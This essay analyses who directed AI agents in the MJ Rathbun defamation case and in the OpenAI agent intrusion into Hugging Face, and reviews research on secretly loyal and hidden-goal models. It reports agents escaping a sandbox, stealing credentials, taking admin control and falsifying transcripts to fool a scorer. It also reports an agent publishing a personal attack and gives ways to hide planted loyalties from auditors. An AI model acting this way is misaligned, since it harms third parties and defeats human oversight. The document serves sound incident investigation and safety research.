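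Writing style can show, at most, who composed a text. The agent's posts are full of dashes, bold phrases and short leading questions, and their tone is solemn throughout. The operator's later statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that someone typed it in a word processor and pasted it in. So a model probably wrote the attack and a person probably wrote the statement, though a model can be told to make spelling mistakes. The style of the attack is weak evidence of whether someone asked for it, because a model's prose looks much the same either way.

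Shambaugh's 5% for a human impostor may look low next to an early Tsinghua University study he cites, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Getting from 54% to 5% would take evidence that a real agent was about 22 times as likely to produce as an impostor. Fifty-nine hours of regular activity could plausibly be that strong. The 54% may also include people who were prompting real agents, which would belong under the second explanation. In early February, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how much people had prompted particular Moltbook posts.

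There is much less evidence on whether anyone ordered the attack. The agent apologised and made no further attacks, which would be odd if someone were using it to troll people. It also wrote on GitHub that its operator advised it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident. But around the same time it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice, and Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

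On the other side, someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story taking off, so people could make money from the attention. Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it. A reader of his second post thought it much more likely that the operator had ordered the attack, and suggested that asking for an emotional response to discrimination might have been enough, without asking for a hit piece. If so, the operator wouldn't have needed a trick that left traces to get around the safeguards that make chatbots refuse to write personal attacks.

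### What the operator's account could not prove

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

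The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that the only response to the bad feedback had been "you should act more professional". (As Shambaugh quotes the statement, one denial lacks the word "not" and literally admits to telling the agent what to say. The sentences around it make a typing slip much more likely.)

*The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a forum post, questions whether the statement came from the real operator. The statement's writer could publish on the agent's blog, which is fairly good evidence of control. But this access also shows that a person could have published the attack there.

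The denial is weak evidence, because nearly every operator who had ordered the attack would deny it too. If all innocent operators and, say, nine in ten guilty ones who made a statement would deny giving the order, the denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of innocence, which would raise the probability of innocence from 50% to 53%. The admissions are more believable because they make the operator look careless, but someone who had ordered the attack might gladly admit to carelessness instead of admitting to the order.

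The operator's most useful disclosure was the agent's SOUL.md, the file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. The file contains no order to attack, but it is belligerent enough that the agent could have attacked without one. The agent had published a matching copy, minus the last few lines, but this is weak confirmation because the operator controlled both accounts. An operator who had ordered the attack would also have wanted to produce a file like this one.

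Nobody can now check the file against the machine it came from. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, so the deletion isn't strong evidence of a cover-up, though the operator could have switched the agent off and kept a copy. The operator had also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Those companies might still have held fragments of the conversation, but an investigator would have needed to identify the companies and get their cooperation.

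### How specific an instruction has to be

If the operator's account is true, the attack was *partly directed*. Nobody ordered it, but someone had given the agent standing instructions that made it more likely. This kind of mix between human direction and an AI acting alone will probably be common, because people give agents general instructions so that they don't have to order each act.

Making an act more likely isn't enough to count as directing it, since giving an agent a blog makes every kind of blog post more likely. A better test is whether the act is a way of carrying out an instruction. The lines in the actual file are vaguer than, for example, "shame any maintainer who rejects your code." That instruction would make the attack a directed one, even though it doesn't name Shambaugh or a date, because it specifies the kind of act and when to do it.

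| Line in the file | Would the attack carry it out? |
|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | No. It describes the agent and asks for nothing |
| "Have strong opinions." | Partly. It covers the tone but not the target |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." | Partly. It gives an occasion and a general response, but no method |
| "Call things out." | Barely. The rest of the entry prefers "charm over cruelty" |
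| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech" | Barely. It might encourage publishing, but not attacking anyone |
| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | No. The first sentence forbids the attack, although the last allows almost anything else |

The line about pushing back comes closest. It matters more because the operator had also told the agent, outside the file, to blog frequently and to answer people without asking first. An agent that follows all three instructions and regards a rejection as bullying could easily publish a complaint about it. Searching a volunteer's history and speculating about his insecurities goes well beyond that, and the file's rule against being an asshole should have prevented it. On this evidence, the operator partly directed the public complaint and was negligent about the personal attack.

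Shambaugh's two versions of the third explanation differ in who wrote the lines. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to update it, so the agent could have made itself more combative over time. The operator claimed not to know when the entry about pushing back, headed "Don't stand down", had appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, another OpenClaw user found that their agent had left most of the standard text alone and added only a short section on what it had learned. This is a single case, but it suggests that heavy self-editing isn't inevitable.

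The spelling mistakes in the lines about God and the First Amendment suggest that a human wrote them. The entry about pushing back has no mistakes, but in the copy that Shambaugh reproduces, it is the only entry with curly apostrophes, which he also noticed in the operator's own statement. This hints that the operator wrote it, although pasting text between programs can also change apostrophes. A dated history of the file, which Shambaugh had asked for before the operator came forward, might have shown who wrote these lines.

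An investigator with the right model could measure how much the operator's file contributed by giving one copy of the agent the default file and another copy the operator's file, then rejecting their code many times. Suppose the default file led to an attack after 1 in 1,000 rejections, and the operator's file after 50 in 1,000. The operator's file would have made an attack fifty times as likely, but the operator could still reasonably have expected any particular rejection not to lead to one. Over twenty rejections, though, the chance of at least one attack would be about 64%.

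The same arithmetic would help someone with many agents. If an executive gave 1,000 agents a vague instruction to protect the company's leadership, knowing that one in twenty would respond by taking access they shouldn't have, the executive could expect about fifty to do so without ordering any of them to. What the executive knew would then matter more than the wording of the instruction. If the executive had seen earlier trials showing its effect, giving the instruction anyway would amount to ordering agents to take that access.

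### Blaming the agent

The right response depends on who was in charge. If the agent acted on a badly written file, for instance, other people running similar files need to know. The reader who suspected a person had ordered the attack also complained that blurring that distinction lets people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent error. Shambaugh says the exact scenario doesn't ultimately matter, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace whether a person orders them or not. That is a reasonable view for a victim to take.

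Operators can plausibly blame the AI because AIs do sometimes cause harm without being told to. The excuse is easy to make when the harm is small, since the operator only has to admit to poor supervision. In a larger case, such as the company whose agents hold administrator rights that nobody approved, an executive could also blame the AI and offer a plausible set of vague instructions as proof. The excuse becomes less believable if the executive then keeps the rights. Rathbun's operator did something slightly similar by leaving the agent running for six days after the attack, which suggests at least indifference or curiosity but doesn't show that the operator ordered the attack.

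The alibi can be properly tested only against records made before the event, because afterwards the person offering it can choose what to show. In this case, the records needed were the dated versions of the personality file and the complete messages between operator and agent, held by someone the operator couldn't overrule. Tracing the agent to its owner by technical means would have identified the operator sooner, but it wouldn't have shown what the operator had asked for.

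Even early records can't rule out a human plan, because someone who intended to blame an agent could write its file months ahead, in vague wording that earlier trials had shown to work. An investigator would therefore also want the records of those trials and a copy of the model to repeat them on.

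## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the company had its own detailed logs, and outside researchers later read much of what the agents had written as they worked. Few incidents involving AI agents have left such full records. In the MJ Rathbun case, almost all the evidence about the agent's instructions came from its operator.

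The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment should have kept them off the internet, but they found a way out and collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data and code. Neither company realised until 20 July that OpenAI's models were responsible.

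### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company's staff could use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. They couldn't tell which model the system used or who was running it.

Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", and it informed the police (the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). It considered whether the model was a commercial service whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a model with public weights and no restrictions. In both cases, a person would have chosen the model for the attack. Hugging Face didn't mention the possibility that a developer had lost track of its own test.

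This was a sensible guess, because people had already used agents to break into companies in the GTG-1002 campaign, and everything Hugging Face reported would fit another campaign of that kind.

| What Hugging Face saw | How people directing agents could produce it |
|---|---|
| Thousands of actions at machine speed | They set the agents going and check on them occasionally |
| A swarm of short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments) | They keep changing machines to make tracing harder |
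| Control channels on public websites | They hide their traffic among ordinary visits |
| Stolen credentials and movement through internal systems | These are the usual steps in a break-in |
| Activity over a weekend | They expect fewer staff to be watching |
| Apparent decoys | They want to distract the defenders |

The apparent decoys show how assuming there is an attacker can bias an investigator's interpretation of the evidence. Hundreds of agents were trying overlapping ideas, many of which led nowhere, and some of those dead ends could easily have looked like deliberate attempts to mislead.

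The choice of data was a better clue. The agents' haul included private files connected with tests of AI hacking ability, which would have been of little use to an ordinary criminal gang. This narrowed the suspects to people or systems with an interest in such tests, but did not rule out a dishonest employee at a rival AI company.

The intruder's restraint was less informative, because a human spy would also avoid breaking things. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

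### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity on the company's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and then to an account at an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its intruder had taken them. OpenAI discovered through this attempt to warn Hugging Face that it was itself responsible for the intrusion, a detail Willison singles out as his favourite in the timeline.

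Hugging Face then reported two more matches. It had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation.

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and the login for the storage account was also publicly exposed, so an unrelated attacker could have found either. OpenAI's report doesn't specify whether the two cancelled credentials came from that dataset or from inside Hugging Face. The server name is better evidence because the server was part of OpenAI's research network. Someone could have planted the name to frame OpenAI, but planting matching commands in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents would have been far harder.

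The timing also matches. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruder on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents noticing around then that their credentials had stopped working.

But the match depended on OpenAI getting in touch. If OpenAI had cleaned up without telling anyone, Hugging Face would have had a server name that might or might not explain the intrusion, and would probably have needed the police to learn more. The match also established only whose agents had done it. If an OpenAI employee had secretly told the agents to attack, the credentials, server name and storage account would still have matched.

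### Warnings that nobody joined up

OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving in similar ways for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed it; OpenAI reports no wider response |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Traced it to the hacking test and its message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
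| 4–5 July | An overloaded server, and signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and restricted access; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Stopped the test, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Each warning could plausibly be explained on its own. A network scan is expected during a hacking test, and a server that fails under heavy use looks like a maintenance problem. Lower-level responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered. In its plans for improvement, OpenAI concedes that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

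The early episodes are also evidence against someone having devised the July attack. The first one OpenAI describes began on 8 May with a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent couldn't reach. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a file of protein data, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Neither task involved hacking or Hugging Face's private data. If someone had devised the attack, it would be odd for the same habits to have appeared two months earlier in agents doing office work and biology. A person could still have noticed the habits and exploited them without having created them.

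Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters story in which unnamed sources described notes that an agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, explaining how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One source said that in earlier tests "monitoring systems had been disconnected". Reuters couldn't establish whether any of this was connected to the July attack. The quoted passage also doesn't specify whether an agent or a person disconnected the monitoring, which an investigator would want to know first.

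### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' transcripts. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models and has called for independent investigations of such incidents, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

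The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The instructions made it clear that other methods would count as failure. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's designers estimate 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

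On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared server, and it asked for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. They quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned, so they started looking for ways to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

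The agents were trying to beat a scorer that read transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using one, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated days before the attack.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
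|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely, but they concluded that learning how the scorer worked mattered more to the agents than finding answers. OpenAI has mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The two accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find, but in both, the agents were trying to pass a test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

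### Why this points away from a human order

The best evidence that no person ordered the intrusion is that investigators can trace how the agents developed the idea. On 9 July the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, reasoned that it might be useful, and asked the others whether anyone had credentials. The next day another agent found some. On 11 July the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. Transcripts of each step show an agent working out what to do from what it had just found. An order from a person would probably appear as a sudden change of direction with no such reasoning before it.

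The attack was also no use to anyone at OpenAI who knew how the test worked. An employee who wanted better scores could have let the agents submit the flags they had calculated. One who wanted Hugging Face's data would have had little reason to use hundreds of agents that were preoccupied with an imaginary scorer and wrote everything down.

According to OpenAI's figures, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This pattern would be expected if agents went looking for help because they were stuck. It is weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, since a person who posted an order on the board would also have reached mostly stuck agents.

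When the agents wanted permission, they asked each other. One found that it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and it asked the other agents on the message board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. Agents working for a human would be more likely to take such a question to that person. Across all the transcripts, the researchers found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human what was going on, and no agent did.

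The agents' reasoning also rules out a misunderstanding. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. The transcripts show that many of the agents regarded what they were doing as cheating and continued anyway, although Fortune had reported in July that they may not have seen it that way.

An agent's written reasoning can be misleading, but here it is more believable than usual because the agents incriminated themselves, writing openly about cheating, stolen credentials and misleading the scorer. If a person had instructed them, it would be strange for them to leave out only that instruction, which would have been their best excuse.

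The transcripts show that one agent managed others, but an investigator who had only the agents' messages could have mistaken this for human management. The agent handed out hundreds of assignments and had others recruit volunteers for risky experiments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that started with it. The agents also had rules for pausing and vetoing each other's plans. Someone used to human hacking groups might have seen this organisation and looked for a person in charge.

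### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7%, contain results that an agent had falsified. The agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no wait. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials. Their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the board, and they acknowledge that a successful falsification might leave no trace.

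The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. That is reassuring about their motives, but the records could still mislead investigators, because a method for deceiving a scorer that reads transcripts would also deceive a person who reads them.

Falsified results can hide what an agent did, but they make it less difficult to tell who was in charge, because the evidence about orders is mainly in the prompts and the chain of thought. A search for agents manipulating their chain of thought to fool the scorer found none. Messages from the board are an exception, because they reach an agent as the result of a command. In principle, an agent could therefore make its transcript show a message that nobody had posted, or leave out a real one.

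An investigator can catch that by comparing the transcripts with a separate copy of the board, which Wijk and colleagues had. The copy also helps fill gaps in the transcripts. When an agent's computing environment reset, the agent lost part of its transcript and its memory of that period, but its posts stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

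OpenAI made the copy of the board on 20 July, after agents had again gained administrator control of the server, which would have let them edit or delete messages. The researchers thought any such changes were unlikely to have affected the copy much, but couldn't rule it out.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine transcripts that were often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They had to use AI for most of the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on.

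It made mistakes that took time to notice, and it tended to take the side of the agents it was reading about. In one summary, it didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive in submitting malicious code under a harmless description. The researchers couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

A bias in favour of the agents wouldn't obviously hide a human culprit, since blaming a person would make the agents look better. A secret loyalty would be a bigger problem, because someone inside OpenAI who could plant one in the model that led the attack might also have planted one in the model that investigated it. Using another company's model for part of the investigation would reduce this risk. Hugging Face did so only because commercial AI services had refused to process its logs, which were full of attack commands. It used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, but its analysis covered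 only its own side of the attack and couldn't reveal anything about orders given inside OpenAI.

The researchers couldn't test the internal research model that about 95% of the agents had run on. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, and it preserves the weights for later study. But it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test with different instructions, such as telling the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts, to see whether they still attacked.

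OpenAI also decided what the researchers could see and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some background on how the main model was trained and used. The researchers state that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it supplied computing credits worth roughly $400,000. The researchers also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text.

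The first transcripts that OpenAI provided were very incomplete. The researchers sampled messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three of the 15 authors. A larger check by OpenAI confirmed that the roughly 285 transcripts the researchers had by then covered only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. They discovered that agents had successfully falsified results only after receiving this fuller set, so a report based on the first selection would have missed it.

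OpenAI kept adding data, which is an encouraging sign of good faith because a company with something to hide would have had little reason to do so. The episode also shows how outsiders can test whether a company has handed over everything. They can find a second record of the same events and check how much of it the first record explains.

### Would a human instigator have shown up?

The researchers were investigating how the agents behaved. Whether a person had directed the agents was not one of the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI, and they did not look for this in any of their twelve searches of the transcripts. The evidence they gathered covers some ways of starting the attack much better than others.

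| What an insider might have done | What could reveal it | What the independent researchers had |
|---|---|---|
| Put the order in the agents' instructions | The prompts | About 1,300 transcripts |
| Posted on the message board under an agent's name | Messages with no author in the transcripts; the server's access logs | A traced sample of 100 messages; they don't report checking the logs |
| Left passwords or instructions where agents would find them | Records of who created each file | No such check reported |
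| Trained the model to behave this way | Training data, and tests on the model | Neither |
| Kept the tests going despite the warnings | Staff messages and approvals | Outside the agreed scope |

A human order in the agents' prompts would almost certainly have come to light. An order posted on the message board is a more serious possibility, because the board could not check who was posting. One agent warned in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone". On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By then the attack was nearly over, and a signature could show only that two messages came from the same source, not that the source was an agent.

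To measure how complete their transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace who wrote them. They traced 99 to agents. This makes it very unlikely that people wrote a large share of the messages, but an instigator might have needed only a few. If a person had written ten of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, a random sample of 100 would have had less than a 2% chance of including one. If a person had written 630, the sample would still have missed them all more than a third of the time.

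Tracing the messages that changed what the agents did would be more useful. The researchers traced several turning points, such as the request for Hugging Face credentials, to an agent's reasoning. But agents had been using exposed Hugging Face credentials since May, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before July. If someone had planted the idea in the spring, the researchers would probably have missed it.

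The independent investigators had even less evidence about training. OpenAI says it trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents, and its own review found that rule-breaking increased during training because it sometimes earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and got credit for the result. This believably explains how the behaviour could have emerged without anyone wanting it. However, the account comes entirely from OpenAI, and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

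The scope also left out the events most like a takeover from within. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security tools. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different research model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. These events are much closer to the example of a company whose agents hold administrator rights that nobody approved. In both cases, an investigator would want to know whether other agents had left everything the agents found, and OpenAI's account is the public's only source on this.

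A human instigator is still very unlikely. The agents' reasoning accounts for the attack step by step, similar behaviour had appeared in unrelated tasks, and neither report mentions anyone using the stolen data. But this conclusion rests on how well the evidence fits an attack without an instigator, not on a search that would have found one. A careful insider who posted two or three messages under an agent's name could have gone unnoticed.

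### Poor precautions or misaligned agents

The public argument has been about whether to blame OpenAI's precautions or its models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security practitioners that the intrusion was primarily a security failure. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer an account in the dry style of a plane-crash report to one about the rise and fall of "agent civilizations".

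Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares the intrusion to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* cites the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 10% of the machines on the internet. The worm is a helpful comparison because one person was clearly responsible for it, yet the damage was accidental.

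OpenAI's first statement gave a different impression because, as Lawfare pointed out, it described the failure as neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment. A company has an obvious interest in attributing such a failure to models of unprecedented ability, which is less embarrassing than admitting that it missed alarms. By August, OpenAI had accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also estimated that the monitoring it had introduced since the intrusion would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

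Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers mostly see the incident as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. In their summary, these researchers expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to reason covertly. The transcripts give the researchers a strong argument. Better barriers might have stopped the agents, but the lack of barriers doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked another company, often after recognising that they had no permission. Kapoor and Narayanan don't deny that the agents were misaligned, but they think extra effort would achieve more if it went into controlling agents. They take some comfort in today's rogue agents being "incompetent at hiding their traces".

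OpenAI's follow-up experiment supports both sides. In a new test based on ExploitGym, giving models the standing instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get could make them more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. The large effect of leaving these out supports the practitioners. But omitting an instruction to stay within bounds isn't the same as asking for a break-in, and the models broke in without being asked.

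By the terms used for the other cases, this one was mixed, because a careless operator ran agents that overstepped. It is less clear whether OpenAI had fully lost control. Its staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, so they could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. But they hadn't understood for the previous week and a half, and during that time their ability to stop the agents didn't help Hugging Face.

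How OpenAI's staff responded to the security gaps they found is evidence about whether anyone wanted those gaps to exist. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI removed the shared password that the agents had been using and reported the software flaw to the server's maker. Nobody who wanted the agents to keep their access would have done that. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to interpret. Someone involved in a plot would have given the same advice, and OpenAI has not published who gave it or what they knew about the message board then.

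## Test models with planted loyalties and hidden goals

The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face intrusion couldn't examine how OpenAI had trained its agents, so they couldn't check whether someone had trained them to attack. Other researchers deliberately give a model a hidden motive, then test whether auditors who don't know the motive can find it. Because these researchers know the right answer, they can count the auditors' successes and failures, which is rarely possible after a real incident.

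### Where a motive came from and what it is

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether someone inserted a model's motive or it emerged from training without anyone intending it. The second is whether the motive is loyalty to a particular principal or something else. The answers combine in four ways.

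| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserted** | An employee of an AI company tampers with training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist plants an ideology in the text a model learns from |
| **Emergent** | A badly designed scoring rule leaves the model loyal to the chief executive | The model comes to value its own survival during training |

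The essay suggests that most cases would involve either planted loyalties or other motives that emerged by accident. If so, finding a loyalty suggests that someone planted it. But an investigator who treats this as a rule will accuse an innocent chief executive when a loyalty emerges by accident, and will miss an extremist when a planted ideology looks like a malfunction. The essay describes planted ideologies as unlikely, because few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and can tamper with a leading company's training, while many more could tamper with it for their own benefit.

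Definitions of "secret loyalty" differ on whether the loyalty's origin matters. Kwon and colleagues' position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, is about undisclosed loyalties to a specific actor. Its accompanying summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Under that definition, an investigator would have to determine where a loyalty came from before calling it a secret loyalty. Here the term also covers emergent loyalties.

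The summary also distinguishes loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model with the narrowest kind responds to one password with one fixed action. A model with the broadest kind looks for chances to help its principal in everything it does. Auditors have few chances to observe a narrow loyalty. A broad one would affect the model's behavior more often, but the model would also judge when it was safe to act. Researchers have so far built only fairly narrow loyalties, and nobody knows whether current methods could produce the broadest kind.

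### Signs that someone inserted a motive

To insert a motive, a person has to interfere with the training process, for example by altering data, changing how answers are scored or editing the weights. The company controls access to these and can record changes, so an insertion may show up in access logs, the change history, the data itself or an unexplained difference between two saved copies of the weights. A motive that emerges from ordinary training requires no such interference, so the essay's author expects incriminating traces to be rarer in those cases.

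An attacker who knows this can prepare the data on outside computers, leaving the company with only a record of the delivery. A chief executive may not have to tamper with anything, because an order to add the data would look like normal business. The trace can also wrongly suggest intent. The change history also lists an author and a date for the badly designed scoring rule in the table, but neither shows that the author wanted a loyal model.

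*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong essay, predicts that attackers will have AI research agents do the technical work. The instructions to these agents may then be the only human step, and they have to be specific enough to act on. Investigators could search for these instructions without understanding everything the agents did afterwards. But safety researchers also ask for models with secret loyalties, so an attacker could describe the project as research. Investigators would then want to know whether the project's data stayed in the experiment or ended up in a product.

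An attacker also has to check that the planted loyalty works. Repeated tests of how a model treats one executive would be hard to explain innocently if they were run before anyone had raised a concern and outside any approved project. An attacker with a copy of the weights could run those tests elsewhere.

#### A short list of principals

An emergent motive could concern almost anything, but only certain people and governments could use a secretly loyal model and have some chance of planting one. The second essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 more if all technical insiders are included. Auditors can work through such a list, for instance by making the same request in different people's names and checking whether the model is more willing to help one of them.

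The tests are easy to guess, so a competent attacker would train the model to pass them. An attacker could also choose a principal nobody would think to list, such as an obscure front company. A longer list produces more false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of flagging an innocent person, testing 25 innocent people gives a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing 2,000 gives about 20 false alarms.

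Comparing models from different companies can help distinguish planted loyalties from emergent motives. One plotter is unlikely to gain access to every leading developer, so a planted loyalty should usually appear in one company's models and not in its rivals'. Emergent motives may well appear in several, because the companies train their models in similar ways. If models from four companies all favour the same foreign government, they probably learned to do so from text they were all trained on. Someone could have planted that text, though, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites evidence that planting material on the public web is practical and fairly cheap. The comparison is also little use when the suspect is a company's own founder, because each company's model might come to favour its own founder by accident, which would look just as specific to one company as a plot.

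#### Recognising the principal

A model that is loyal to a person may need to find out what that person currently wants and to tell them apart from an impostor, whereas a model whose only goal is its own survival has no principal to take orders from. The loyal model might recognise its principal by a password, by facts only the principal would know, or by the principal's writing style. Investigators can look for a channel through which the model receives and verifies instructions. They can also impersonate the suspected principal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

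An attacker could make a model's recognition of its principal depend on something investigators can't imitate, or plant a loyalty that doesn't require recognition. For example, a model that favours a government can learn what the government wants from the news, without any private contact. Secret messages don't prove that a model has a human principal either, since OpenAI's agents left messages for one another while trying to pass a test, so investigators have to establish who was exchanging messages with the model.

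#### Design for concealment

As with safety tests whose code the trainers could see, a loyalty that seems fitted to the company's particular audits suggests that a person designed it. Someone with access to the weights could also alter them in ways that ordinary training would almost never produce, for example to make later retraining less effective. Such an alteration would be much stronger evidence of human design than the loyalty itself.

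But a company that retrains a model each time an audit finds a problem can end up with a well-hidden flaw by accident. An attacker can exploit this by making a planted loyalty look like an ordinary quirk. Such a loyalty is easier to find but harder to blame on anyone, so a founder who expects to survive an embarrassing discovery might prefer it.

The audit tools may also have been compromised. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which a few dozen altered training examples put a hidden weakness into a safety filter. The filter's performance otherwise changed so little that testers could miss the weakness.

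### Four teams and a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal without knowing anything about it beforehand. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The model therefore aimed for high scores even when the answers that earned them weren't what users wanted. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

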